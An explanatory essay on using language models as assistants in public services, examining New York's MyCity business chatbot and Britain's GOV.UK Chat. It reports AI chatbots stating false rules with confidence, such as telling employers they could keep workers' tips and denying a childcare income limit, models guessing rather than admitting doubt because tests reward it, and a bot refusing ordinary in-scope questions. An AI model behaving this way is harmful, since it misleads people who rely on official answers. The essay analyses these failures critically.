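# Using language models as assistants, not authorities, in public services

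## What separates an assistant from an authority

Governments, clinics, courts, schools and newsrooms now use language models to answer questions, check professionals' work and draft text. A language model is a computer program, trained on large amounts of text, that writes an answer by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. The people who depend on the output often have something at stake, such as a tax bill, a prescription or custody of a child. They may also get it from an official website or a professional, and can easily mistake a model's answer for the official rule. An institution uses a model as an assistant when the model helps someone find, check or write something, but the official rule, diagnosis or ruling still comes from the source or person entitled to give it.

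### Why a fluent answer is no evidence of a true one

Developers train a language model to produce a plausible continuation of a text, which is not necessarily a true one. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that when the model lacks the answer, the most probable continuation is still a fluent and confident-looking sentence. The result is usually called hallucination, which is content presented as fact that is invented or unsupported by the model's source.

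In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model at the time, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn. Three popular chatbots, working without web search, each gave a different wrong title for his doctoral dissertation.

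Kalai and colleagues give two reasons why language models make false statements. The first is that some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't learn them from its initial training text the way it learns spelling. Anyone who can generate only valid statements can also tell valid statements from invalid ones, so generating is at least as hard as judging. Under their assumptions, a model's rate of false statements is at least roughly twice its error rate when it sorts true statements from false ones. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, they expect a model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after initial training. Later training could teach the model not to answer when it is unsure, but the second reason is that most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a model that always guesses outscores an equally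 able one that admits doubt. The analysis also covers models that search documents before they answer.

Newer models may well get Kalai's birthday right, but their right and wrong answers still look the same to a reader. Asking again does little to check an answer. Yorke (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, had the model GPT-4o sort 1,200 questions to the UK Prime Minister into 21 policy topics, using eight different set-ups. On 191 questions, all eight gave the same label, but human coders had chosen a different one. The coders may have been wrong on some of these, but no one can tell which from the set-ups' agreement.

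### Three questions

Whether a language model is an assistant or an authority depends mostly on the arrangements around it. With an assistant, the rule or fact comes from a source outside the model, a person or body entitled to decide makes the decision, and someone identifiable is responsible for correcting errors. A model works as an authority to the extent that people take its output as the rule, or the output takes effect without anyone else deciding. A model can be an assistant in one respect and an authority in another. For example, a chatbot may quote official guidance faithfully, but its answers may still be final because its users have nobody else to ask.

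Philosophers also write about epistemic authority, which is easy to confuse with institutional authority. An epistemic authority is someone in a much better position than you to know about a subject, and able and willing to help you with it. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, argues that some AI systems could qualify, though few yet meet his conditions. Institutional authority doesn't depend on knowing more, so a tax office's ruling binds even a professor who knows tax law better. A model could therefore become accurate enough to be an authority in Lange's sense without acquiring any right to decide or any duty to compensate.

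Many deployers (the bodies that use a system, not the companies that built it) rely on a disclaimer. According to Gizmodo, Leigh Osofsky, a law professor who has studied automated government guidance with Joshua Blank, recommends that government chatbots make clear that their output isn't legally binding. That is fair warning, but it settles none of the three questions. It doesn't show where a claim came from, and it doesn't leave the decision to an official. A taxpayer who reads that an expense is not deductible and leaves it off the return has acted on the answer before any official has looked at the matter.

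Under the disclaimer, users bear the loss from any errors. Zelenak, drawing on Blank and Osofsky's book, explains in *The Brave New World of Automated Agency Guidance* that American taxpayers cannot hold the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, to informal guidance that was wrong in their favour, even just to escape a penalty. The IRS tool that Blank and Osofsky studied is an automated decision tree, and none of the tools they studied wrote its own text. The problem is therefore older than language models, which add the risk of invented answers.

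### Four arrangements

Public services use language models in four main ways:

- The model answers the public, as New York City's chatbot did for business owners with questions about city rules.
- The model checks a professional, as in a group of Kenyan primary care clinics where it comments on clinicians' decisions.
- The model drafts text that a professional signs, such as the chest X-ray reports in studies that *Prioritizing human-AI collaboration in healthcare* surveys.
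- The model decides, which is the aim of a programme in Utah for renewing prescriptions.

Utah's programme for renewing prescriptions with AI shows why it is important to look at what a system does now as well as what its sponsors announce. In January 2026 the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) presented it as the first state-approved programme in the country to let an AI system take part legally in decisions about renewals. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* describes a design in which physicians review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, after which the system sends renewals to the pharmacy by itself. In the spring, however, the state's AI office told the state medical licensing board that physicians were still reviewing every recommendation. TechTarget's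 *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that, at five months, the system had proposed renewal in 72% of cases and the reviewing physicians had agreed with 91% of those proposals. At that stage the system was an assistant, though the plan was for it to renew prescriptions without review later. Doctronic, the company behind it, has bought malpractice insurance for the system, but Michelle Mello of Stanford found the contract unclear on the company's accountability if errors injure patients.

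### Five safeguards

In source-grounded retrieval, the system first searches a set of documents, often a curated set that the institution has approved, and the model then answers from the passages it finds. This is meant to keep the model from inventing information, but it cannot catch a source that has gone out of date. In *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026) describe how families' written plans went out of date at a large Canadian child welfare agency when new crises overtook the goals in them. For example, a parent under house arrest could no longer work on a goal about visits. A model can correctly match a caseworker's note to such a plan and still miss what the family now needs.

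An audit log is a stored record from which an outsider can reconstruct how the system produced an answer and how people used it. It helps settle disputes that nobody could resolve without a record. However, a wrong answer in the log will go unnoticed unless someone goes back to examine it. The log also has to be preserved. Yorke, for example, lost the raw outputs of the original experiment when the cloud environment that held them was deleted.

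Error reporting lets users, staff and outsiders report a wrong answer, and makes someone responsible for acting on it. It can catch mistakes that testing missed, but only if someone notices them. Osofsky and Blank found that the IRS's simplified explanations sometimes lead people to forgo deductions they are entitled to, according to the UNC School of Law's *Automated Government Systems Help Millions Access Legal Guidance, but Accuracy Concerns Remain*. Someone who overpays this way without realizing it has no reason to report the error.

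Human review means a check by a person who can change or stop the output before it takes effect. It should catch individual bad answers, but it fails when an error looks right to the reviewer, and automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking) makes that more likely. Pressure on the reviewer can also make review fail. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026) describes a doctor who judges a thyroid nodule benign when an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. Overriding the tool means extra documentation and, if the tool is right, liability for a delayed diagnosis. Review also depends on which outputs reach a person. When Yorke referred every output that scored below 0.99 to a person, the share referred ranged from 0.9% to 41.0% across all eight set-ups.

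Periodic reassessment repeats the tests on a schedule, and whenever the model, the sources or the rules change, to detect shifts in performance after launch. A test of average performance cannot detect changes in individual cases when the average stays steady. Yorke's set-ups each matched the human coders on between 68.2% and 70.3% of questions, yet 24.3% of the questions received different labels depending on the set-up. Even with nothing changed, five runs of one set-up gave 5.42% of questions more than one label.

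### Verifiable and contestable

An answer is verifiable if a reader can check its claims against an identified source with reasonable effort. For official decisions, *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) sets a stricter standard, requiring an explanation to be consistent with the statute as well as make sense to the reader. An answer or decision is contestable if the person affected can challenge it before someone with the power to change it. According to *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026), this requires a channel people can reach, a review on a defined timeline and a duty to respond to substantial points.

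A tax chatbot that links to the statute gives verifiable answers, because the taxpayer can open the link and find any mistake. But if the taxpayer has already relied on a wrong answer, nobody can make the IRS honour it, because any dispute over the bill depends on the statute. If a housing office refuses an application based on a model's summary of the file, and names no sources but offers an appeal, the refusal is contestable because an appeal officer can reverse it. However, the applicant has to guess which statement to challenge.

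Having a professional review a model's output doesn't in itself give the person affected a way to challenge it. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) points out that work on human oversight usually focuses on the professional who uses the system and neglects the person the decision affects. For example, a doctor may be free to overrule a model while the patient has no way to ask the doctor to do so.

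### Should staff follow a better model more often?

Moon and colleagues hold that public-service work needs human discretion and that models should only support it. They used Llama 3.1, a small model that can run on an agency's own computers, to label whether each of 6,031 notes from 100 child welfare cases showed progress towards a goal in the family's plan. A researcher labelled the same notes by hand and consulted agency staff on the doubtful ones. The team measured agreement between the two sets of labels with Cohen's kappa, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Kappa was 0.60 for the shortest cases, 0.40 for long ones and 0.47 for the longest.

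Some of the errors look fixable, such as the model's failure to recognise a hospital's acronym, but one ambiguity does not. A plan called for the agency to engage separated parents in working with a mediator, and the caseworker ended up unwillingly doing the mediating. The agency's co-authors could see it both ways when asked whether this counted as progress on the plan, with management likelier to say no. The study covers one agency and one small model from 2024, so its scores are a poor guide to current systems, but even a stronger model would have no agreed answer to match in that case.

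The opposing argument comes mainly from medicine, and Lange sets out its general form: if a source reliably outperforms you, mixing your own judgment into its answer risks making the result worse, so you should defer to it entirely. Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla apply this to doctors in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, a 2026 essay in JAMA. They expect that when a model is better than a human, keeping the human in the loop to correct its errors will worsen its performance. Their evidence, which Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) summarises, includes a meta-analysis of 106 experiments. It found that pairing people with AI improved results where people alone had outperformed the AI, and worsened them where the AI alone had done better.

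*RareLens* (2026) reports a test on rare diseases in which the model alone fully succeeded in 21.3% of cases, physicians using it in 10.0%, and physicians without it in 0.8%. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* records a keynote in which Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard described 227 radiologists whose accuracy did not improve on average with AI help, because they gave its output too little weight. He proposes that AI read the cases where its confidence is high and leave the rest to clinicians.

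Emanuel and his co-authors concede that most of their evidence comes from simulated cases. Two of them also have a financial interest in the outcome: Neal Khosla runs the health company Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, the physician objects that better scores on tasks are not the same as better care. He cites the trial in the Kenyan clinics, where the model improved the documentation of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not affect treatment failure, the main clinical outcome.

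Lange's own view lies in between. Users should defer by default to a system with a proven advantage, unless the question lies outside the domain where the system was validated, there is evidence of bias or recurring errors, a comparably reliable person or system disagrees, or the user knows something the system probably did not consider. The last exception applies to the caseworker who knows about the house arrest. Procedure also matters. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) finds that people often don't follow correct advice they disagree with, and that accuracy improves when the person and the AI judge separately and a tiebreaker settles their disagreements. In the *RareLens* test, physicians committed to an assessment before seeing the model's output, which may partly explain why they gained less than they could have.

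The case for following the model is strongest where later evidence shows who was right, as it often does with a diagnosis. It is much weaker for the caseworker turned mediator, where trained people disagree about what counts as right. Accuracy also doesn't settle who is responsible when the model is wrong. Liability for AI errors was still largely unaddressed when Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) presented the JAMA essay alongside the American Medical Association's insistence that physicians stay in the loop.

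## New York City's business chatbot, 2023 to 2026

On 16 October 2023 Mayor Eric Adams of New York launched MyCity Business, a website for people who run or want to open a business in the city. It included a chatbot that answered typed questions using an OpenAI model on Microsoft's cloud service. The launch announcement, *Mayor Adams Releases First-of-Its-Kind Plan For Responsible Artificial Intelligence Use* (NYC Mayor's Office, 2023), promised owners trusted information from more than 2,000 city web pages, on subjects including how to comply with regulations and avoid fines.

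Adams expected the bot to be accurate because the city had chosen its sources. In the NYC Mayor's Office's *Transcript* (2023) of the launch, he warns that the open internet is full of misinformation and says the city was limiting the bot to information it knew to be accurate. Kevin Kim, the commissioner for small business, told owners they would never again have to go from page to page to find what they needed. The city was offering the bot both as a way to find the official pages and as a replacement for reading them.

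In March 2024 The Markup, a news site that investigates technology, published *NYC's AI Chatbot Tells Businesses to Break the Law* (2024) with the local newsrooms THE CITY and Documented. The bot had said employers could take a cut of their workers' tips. It had told restaurants they could refuse cash, although a 2020 city law requires businesses to accept it. It had also told landlords they could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers, a form of public rent assistance. Turning these tenants away is illegal discrimination in New York, except in some small buildings where the landlord or the landlord's family lives. The Markup found that one reporter got the right answer on vouchers, but ten of its staff who asked the same question all got the wrong one.

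### A correct source and a false conclusion

The tips answer is the most instructive of these errors because the bot had found a real official page. The answer, quoted by Wilkins in *Mamdani Shuts Down NYC's Disastrous AI Chatbot*, first correctly reported the city's information on payroll and tips, which says that employers must report the tips their staff declare and that an employee who receives $20 or more a month in tips must declare all of them to the employer. The bot then wrote "therefore" and concluded that the employer could take a portion of the tips.

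The conclusion doesn't follow, because a duty to report tips doesn't determine who may keep them. State labour law governs that, and it forbids employers to take tips, with some qualifications included in LegalFix's copy of the statute. For example, employers can count some tips towards the minimum wage, and waiters can share theirs with busboys.

Groundedness is the degree to which the retrieved passages support an answer's claims. The first part of the tips answer was grounded, but the last part wasn't. Limiting the bot to official pages restricted its sources, but not what it inferred from them. An owner who checked the payroll page would have found the reporting rules as the bot had given them, and might have been reassured. To catch the mistake, the owner had to notice that the page didn't support the conclusion, then look elsewhere for the actual rule. Many of the bot's answers had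 no links to check.

The answer about cash failed in another way. It stated that no city regulation required businesses to accept cash, which is hard to support from a few retrieved passages. If the search finds no such rule, the bot can properly report only that it found none. New rules raise the same difficulty. When Entrepreneur asked about displaying prices that include a credit card surcharge, the bot gave an answer that legislation had made wrong that February.

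### Warnings, a newer model and a wider remit

The city kept the bot online and strengthened its warnings. The original page described the bot as trained to provide official business information, with a small note that it might occasionally produce incorrect, harmful or biased content. According to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence*, the city then labeled it a beta product and told users to double-check its answers and not to treat them as legal or professional advice. The bot answered yes when reporters asked whether they could use it for professional business advice.

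Andrew Rigie, who runs a trade group for the city's restaurants and bars, objected that a tool is pointless if he has to check every answer with his lawyers (TechRadar, *Faulty AI that told people to break the law*). The warnings also didn't fix the errors. *New York City's AI chatbot has been telling businesses to break the law* (Offenhartz, 2024) reports that days later the bot was still suggesting that an employer could fire a worker for complaining about sexual harassment. Adams replied that new technology is improved by letting users find the problems. But these users had come to the site because they didn't know the rules, so they were poorly placed to notice when the bot got them wrong.

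In the summer of 2024 the city replaced the chatbot's underlying model, GPT-3.5, with the more capable GPT-4. citymeetings.nyc's *Development process and upgrades of MyCity chatbot* (2024) records that in September Council Member Jennifer Gutiérrez told Matthew Fraser, the city's chief technology officer, that people had still been getting inaccurate answers the week before. Fraser told the City Council in response that the bot now turned away questions outside its scope. He added that his staff had looked up every time someone had asked one of the questions in the press reports, and had found very few cases beyond those already reported.

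Neither side could cite a published error rate. A month later, another official told the Council that errors had fallen, but he could not say by how much or describe the testing before launch (citymeetings.nyc, *Council member Bottcher questions OTI about city's small business chatbot accuracy*, 2024). Fraser had mentioned substantial in-house testing and sessions in which members of the public tried the bot. citymeetings.nyc's *Future updates and expansion of MyCity's chatbot capabilities* (2024) records that those sessions asked people about the bot's look and feel, which gave the city little evidence of whether its answers were right.

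Fraser could search past questions only because the city kept a log. The log recorded questions and answers but, as he explains in citymeetings.nyc's *AI chatbot data collection and maintenance in MyCity* (2024), nothing that identified the users. This protected their privacy, but it also prevented the city from using the log to contact an owner who had received a wrong answer. The bot's page also promised to delete data within 30 days, except for the city's review of questions to improve the answers. An owner fined months later for following the bot's advice might have found no record of that advice.

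In March 2025 the city extended the bot from business questions to general city services, using articles written for 311, its telephone information line.

### Fifty negative ratings

In December 2025, the city's elected Comptroller, Brad Lander, published an audit of the whole MyCity programme, *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation's MyCity System*. The auditors and the Office of Technology and Innovation, which ran the bot, disagreed about how well it performed. They drew on largely the same records but came to very different percentages.

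| Figure | What it counts | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| 71.4% (auditors) | 50 negative ratings | 70 ratings in July and August 2025 |
| About 2.3% (agency's method) | The same 50 negative ratings | More than 2,200 questions in those months |
| Over 95% (agency) | Answers the agency judged accurate | Questions recorded in its review |
| 84.8% to 92.7% (auditors) | Answers the agency judged accurate | Questions asked, by week in August 2025 |

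The first two figures come from thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beside the bot's answers. The agency put negative feedback at about 2.25% of all responses. The auditors correctly objected that this treats everyone who didn't press a button as satisfied. But their own figure of 71.4% covers only the roughly 3% of responses that users rated, and annoyed users may be more likely to leave a rating.

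If there were exactly 2,200 questions and each rating correctly judged a different answer, the bot gave at least 50 bad answers, or 2.3%. Nobody rated 2,130 of the answers, so the error rate could be anywhere from 2.3%, if none of those were bad, to 99%, if all of them were.

The ratings aren't reliable judgments of accuracy either. An employer who is wrongly told he may keep some of the tips has no reason to press thumbs down, while one who gets a correct but unwelcome answer might. Users may also press it because the bot declined to answer, which is a failure of service but not a false statement. The people whom the worst errors would hurt, such as a waiter who loses tips or a tenant with a voucher, weren't in the conversation to rate the answers.

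User ratings help identify answers that someone should review, but they can't show how many answers are wrong. To measure that, people who know the rules have to check a sample of answers chosen regardless of complaints, as evaluators did for GOV.UK Chat, the British government's assistant.

### The missing questions

Agency staff reviewed answers every week, and the agency's claim of over 95% accuracy comes from those reviews. The auditors found that the agency had divided the number of accurate answers by the number of questions recorded in the review, which was smaller than the number users had asked. Dividing by the number asked gave an accuracy of between 84.8% and 92.7%.

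In a hypothetical example, users ask 100 questions, the review records 90 of them, and staff judge 86 of the answers accurate. For the same answers, the accuracy rate is 95.6% (86 out of 90) by the agency's method and 86% (86 out of 100) by the auditors'.

If the agency's rate in the worst week of August was between 95% and 99%, the range it claimed, and the auditors kept the same count of accurate answers, then between 11% and 14% of that week's questions were missing from the agency's denominator. Which rate is fairer depends on what those questions were. The auditors' method counts all of them as failures. That is right if they were genuine questions that the bot handled badly, but too harsh if they were spam or abuse, which the agency also monitored. The audit doesn't establish which they were. The auditors also report that the agency's rate left out answers its own reviewers had marked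 as having "Room for Improvement". If the agency dropped these from the denominator too, putting them back would lower the rate further.

Even if both sides agreed on an accuracy rate, it would not show how many errors were minor, such as a wrong opening time, and how many were serious, such as advice to break the law. At 95% accuracy, about 110 of 2,200 answers would be inaccurate, and at 84.8%, about 330 would be.

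A bot can also have a high accuracy rate because it answers few questions, so the rate needs to be read alongside an answer rate, which is the share of questions within the system's scope that the bot answers. One of the agency's weekly reports examined 48 questions that the bot should have answered and found that it had failed to answer 23, including who the mayor was and how to apply for childcare. The auditors don't explain how the agency selected the 48, so the answer rate of 52% may not hold for the service as a whole. But The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* also notes that the city appeared to have narrowed the range of questions the bot would take. Refusing to answer is safer than inventing a rule, but it doesn't help a parent who needs the childcare form.

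### The same question, asked again

The auditors also tested the bot themselves. When they asked whether a restaurant could leave its trash five feet from its property line, the bot replied that it had no information and covered only city government topics. They asked again and got a detailed answer. A question about summer camps got a useful reply when it ended "for 5 year old kid" but not when it ended "for kid 5 year old". Writing "nyc" instead of "NYC" could also change the response.

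People who write standard English will rarely notice a fault like this. The auditors concluded that it may most affect people with learning disabilities and those who speak English as a second language. The inference is reasonable, but they drew it from a few paired questions and didn't measure how such users fared.

Inconsistency also makes errors harder to report. After the first press reports, a tenants' lawyer posted a screenshot in which the bot said tenants could not withhold rent when a landlord fails to make repairs. The Markup's reporters asked the bot his exact question twice and got two responses that were both very different from his. Staff who try to reproduce a complaint may also see a good answer and close the case, unless they have a log of what the user saw.

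A weekly review that reads each logged answer once can easily miss inconsistencies, since each answer may look acceptable by itself. The auditors distrusted the agency's August report partly because it recorded no inconsistent responses. Elsewhere in the audit, however, they say the July and August reports listed inconsistent or inaccurate responses among the issues to fix, so it isn't clear exactly what the agency had noticed. To find inconsistencies, reviewers need to ask the same question in several wordings and on several dates.

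### The agency's reply and the removal

The agency rejected all seven of the audit's recommendations, most of which concerned the wider MyCity programme. The one about the bot called for red-teaming, or structured attempts to make it fail. In its written reply, printed with the audit (New York City Comptroller, 2025), the agency said it already did this and reviewed responses every week. It accused the auditors of relying on "isolated examples without proportional context" and argued that generative AI may give different answers to the same question.

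The agency had a point about the examples. The auditors acknowledged that their test results could not be projected to the whole service, so a handful of bad replies can't refute a claim of 95% accuracy, but they can cast doubt on a report that found no inconsistency. The agency's evidence of red-teaming was a one-page summary of a 2023 test, with too little detail for the auditors to tell whether it had covered inaccurate or inconsistent answers. If variation is inherent in the technology, that is a reason to test for it more often. By then the bot had been in public use for two years, and officials told the auditors they had no plans to take it out of beta.

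Adams's successor, Zohran Mamdani, ended the service soon after taking office in January 2026. At a press conference about the city's budget gap, he called the bot "functionally unusable" and put its cost at around half a million dollars. His spokesperson said a member of his transition team had seen the coverage by The Markup and THE CITY and suggested that cutting the bot could save money. By 4 February the city had taken it down and left a notice directing visitors to NYC.gov, the city's main website.

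## GOV.UK Chat: answers drawn only from official guidance

Like New York's chatbot, the British government's GOV.UK Chat was built to answer only from official pages, but it has more steps between the page and the answer, and the government has published figures on how well it works. The bot answers typed questions using the guidance on GOV.UK, the single website where British government departments publish their guidance. The Government Digital Service (GDS), which runs the site, opened the bot to users of the GOV.UK phone app on 26 March 2026 without publicity and launched it officially on 14 May. Between those dates, more than 7,800 people used it and it handled more than 15,000 questions, according to GDS's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026). Demand was highest for answers on tax, driving and transport, and benefits.

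### One question, step by step

The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), which publishes guidance for taxpayers, tested the bot that May. In one question in LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026), someone with a £33,000 pension asks whether to give back "my heating payment". This is the winter fuel payment, which people may have to repay if their total taxable income is above £35,000.

GOV.UK has more than 700,000 pages. Before anyone asks a question, the Government Digital Service (GDS) uses software to filter out the types of document that are likely to contain personal data or that don't suit a chatbot. In October 2025 this left about 100,000 pages, according to *DSIT*, GDS's official transparency record for the tool. The launch publicity put the number at 80,000. The filter also favours authoritative and current pages, so that the model doesn't treat an old or minor document as the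 rule.

The software then splits each page at its headings into passages, roughly 700,000 of them, and keeps the headings attached. Without the headings, a sentence about repaying money above an income limit could reach the model with nothing to show which payment it was about. Whenever a department publishes or updates a page, the search index receives the new version. This protects against answers based on old rules, as long as the department has updated the page.

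When a question arrives, a pattern check looks for email addresses, phone numbers and card numbers, and rejects the question if it finds one. The pension figure passes this check. A guardrail (an automatic check that can block a question or an answer) stops inappropriate requests before the model writes anything.

A language model also sorts each question by intent. According to the Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), it separates greetings, requests for advice and questions that guidance can answer, and chooses how to respond to each. This keeps the bot from answering harmful or irrelevant questions and from acting as an adviser. The pension question is close to a request for advice because it asks for a ruling on one person's case, but the bot treated it as a question it could answer.

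GOV.UK Chat then runs a semantic search, which looks for passages similar in meaning to the question. A separate model has already turned every passage into a list of numbers, and it does the same to the question. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists, so a user who doesn't know the scheme's official name can ask about a "heating payment" and still find guidance on the winter fuel payment. A search for exact words might miss that page.

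An old announcement about winter fuel payments may match the meaning of a question as closely as the current guidance does, but be less authoritative. GDS's content specialists therefore reviewed every type of document on GOV.UK and gave each type a weight. The system uses these weights to re-rank the results so that current, relevant guidance comes first.

The system sends the best passages to Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, and instructs it to answer only from them, ignore its training data and cite the pages it used. GDS says this step makes answers more accurate and prevents invented web links. Because a model can still depart from its instructions, a language model then checks the draft for tone, quality and anything that amounts to advice. The user sees the answer only if it passes.

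LITRG's tester got the answer "No, you do not need to give back your winter fuel payment." Further down, the bot suggested checking whether the person's income was over the threshold and linked to the correct guidance, so the search had found the right subject. But the opening "No" is right only if the person has no taxable income besides the pension, and nothing in the question showed that.

### How GDS judges an answer

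GDS assesses the bot on six criteria:

- groundedness in the retrieved GOV.UK passages
- relevance and answer rate, meaning that answers address the question and the bot deals properly with questions outside its scope
- factual accuracy, meaning that every fact agrees with GOV.UK
- factual completeness, meaning that answers include all the necessary details
- reliability, meaning that performance and answers stay consistent
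- reputational safety, meaning that the bot avoids inappropriate or inaccurate content

New York's argument over percentages shows why it helps to distinguish accuracy from answer rate. An answer can also be grounded yet incomplete, when it draws only on the retrieved passages but omits a condition.

The evaluation takes three forms. In automated tests, GDS runs the bot on a set of questions paired with ideal answers and scores the results with a language model and other tools. The scores include factual precision, the share of an answer's statements that are correct, and factual recall, the share of the necessary facts that the answer contains. These tests are quick enough to repeat after every change, but they cover only the questions someone thought to include.

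In manual evaluation, content designers and subject experts from GDS and other departments read real conversations and judge the answers. GDS also had specialists, including the government's AI Security Institute, try to make the bot fail. Live monitoring, the third form, tracks the bot in use and flags possible problems for a person to review. It covers questions nobody anticipated, but an automatic monitor may not flag a confident answer that leaves out a condition.

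GDS requires every improvement to work across the whole site, because the bot covers far too many topics for GDS to fix bad answers one at a time. An error caused by a badly written page is simpler to fix, because the department can rewrite the page.

### What the pilots found

The Government Digital Service ran two public pilots before the launch. In the web pilot, 10,136 users asked 23,838 questions, and in the four-week app pilot, 641 users asked 2,670. Its *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90%, that the bot now answers 88% of the questions within its scope, and that an answer takes 10.7 seconds on average. Users also tried 508 times to trick the bot into giving an inappropriate or harmful response, and the guardrails stopped every attempt.

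For the 90% figure, assessors rate an answer accurate only if it meets all the standards of published GOV.UK content. An answer that covers two parts of a question correctly but misses a third is rated inaccurate, and GDS reports that many of the failures are of this kind. The figure therefore doesn't mean that one answer in ten is false. Like New York's figures, it doesn't separate minor failures from serious ones.

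A user's chance of getting an accurate answer depends on both the answer rate and the accuracy rate. Suppose people ask 100 questions within the bot's scope. If the bot answers 88% of them and 90% of those answers are accurate, about 79 questions get an accurate answer, nine get an answer that falls short in some way, and 12 get none.

This calculation assumes that both rates come from the same set of questions. GDS reviewed the answers to 1,338 in-scope questions in the app pilot, but it didn't report whether both percentages are based on them. If they are, the 90% must be a share of the answers given, because a bot that answers 88% of questions can't answer 90% of them accurately. If GDS also counts a reply that covers only part of a question as an answer, the 88% includes some questions from people who still had to look elsewhere.

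The rise from 76% to 90% came partly from GDS's own changes and partly from better models, and GDS doesn't say how much each contributed. GDS chose more powerful models for their accuracy, even though they were slower. Showing each answer as the model writes it would shorten the wait, and users liked this in tests, but GDS would first have to redesign some of its guardrails.

The satisfaction figures are much weaker evidence. GDS reports that 73% of surveyed app users found the bot useful and 64% were satisfied. It lists 45 survey responses for the app pilot, which would match those percentages if 33 people found the bot useful and 29 were satisfied. The pilot also ran only on Apple devices, among people who had agreed to try a test version. After the soft launch, GDS reported the same level of performance among ordinary app users but gave no new percentages.

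### The right page and the missing condition

Once the bot was public, LITRG and other outsiders asked it their own questions. LBC's *New government AI chatbot accused of offering 'misleading' tax advice* includes exchanges between the bot and Dan Neidle, founder of the think tank Tax Policy Associates. The consumer organisation Which? asked it questions that its readers often raise.

| Tester | Question | Answer | Problem |
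|---|---|---|---|
| LITRG | Does £5,000 of bank interest require a tax return? | It is below the £10,000 threshold, but other factors may require one | None found |
| LITRG | Must someone with a £33,000 pension repay the heating payment? | No, with a later suggestion to check total income | The first line ignores other income |
| Neidle | Does a £1,000 rise from £99,000 affect tax-free childcare? | No, because the scheme has no upper income limit | There is a limit of £100,000 |
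| Neidle | Is there tax to pay on two MacBooks sold for £1,300? | It depends on whether capital gains tax applies to the profit | Capital gains tax doesn't apply to a MacBook |
| Which? | How does tax on rental income work? | The tax-free allowance, reporting limits and registration deadline | Several conditions missing |
| Which? | How does Making Tax Digital work? | Detailed thresholds and dates | None found |

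LITRG also got a wrong answer about the tax on giving a house to a sister. It judged the bot's accuracy on tax to be below 90%, but noted that its sample was much smaller than the government's and covered only tax. Both findings can be right. For example, if a third of questions were about tax and the bot got 80% of those and 95% of the rest right, its overall accuracy would be 90%. GDS hasn't published an accuracy rate for tax alone, although tax is one of the subjects people ask about most.

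In its answer about rental income, the bot correctly told Which? that the first £1,000 is tax-free, but not that a landlord must choose between this allowance and deducting actual expenses. It also left out the limits on deducting mortgage interest and the Making Tax Digital rules, which since April 2026 have applied to landlords and self-employed people earning more than £50,000. The bot explained Making Tax Digital in detail when Which? asked about it by name, so it had access to the information. But a landlord who had never heard of the scheme wouldn't have known to ask.

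Such a gap can arise in several ways. Splitting a page may put a rule in one passage and its exception in another, and the search may retrieve only the rule. Even if the model receives both, it may drop the exception to keep the answer short. Sometimes the detail isn't in the sources. Tax Adviser's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) points out that the bot doesn't draw on the manuals of HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority. In other cases, such as the pension question, the answer depends on a fact about the user that the bot doesn't have. A check that compares the answer with the retrieved passages will miss most of these gaps, because the passages support every sentence in the answer.

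Scores based on counting facts also understate the damage from omissions. If a complete answer contains five facts and the bot gives four of them correctly, its factual precision is 100% and its recall is 80%. Those scores are the same whether the missing fact is a helpline's opening hours or an income limit that changes the answer from yes to no. GDS's strict standard at least fails the answer in both cases.

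The childcare answer is worse than an omission because it denies that the limit exists. A few retrieved passages can rarely support such a denial, and the New York bot's answer about cash had the same problem. Neidle's imagined pay rise ends at exactly £100,000. Even a parent who keeps the benefit at that salary would have no reason, after reading this answer, to check for a limit before accepting the next rise.

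Ian Murray, the minister for digital government, responded that the bot had been "tested to essentially destruction" and was much more accurate than people. The government also stressed that the bot offers information about services, not guidance. Murray may be right about the comparison, since helpline staff make mistakes too, but he cited no figures. A fair test would involve asking the bot and helpline staff the same questions and having assessors mark the answers without knowing which came from the bot.

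The argument that the bot only provides information is less convincing. In the UK government's launch press release, *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support*, ministers promised "clear, reliable answers" that would remove the need to call helplines or search through thousands of pages. The sample questions included "What is Pension Credit and would I get it?", and answering the second half requires applying the rules to a particular person. Neidle complained that the bot gives the impression of providing advice, and the press release also gives that impression of the bot.

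GDS is more careful inside the app, where three introductory screens explain the bot's purpose, warn that AI makes mistakes and describe how it uses people's data. Every answer also links to its sources. Even so, the Government Digital Service's *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026) reports that users said the bot felt more capable than they had expected from a government chatbot. That reflects well on the design, but it may also lead people to check the answers less.

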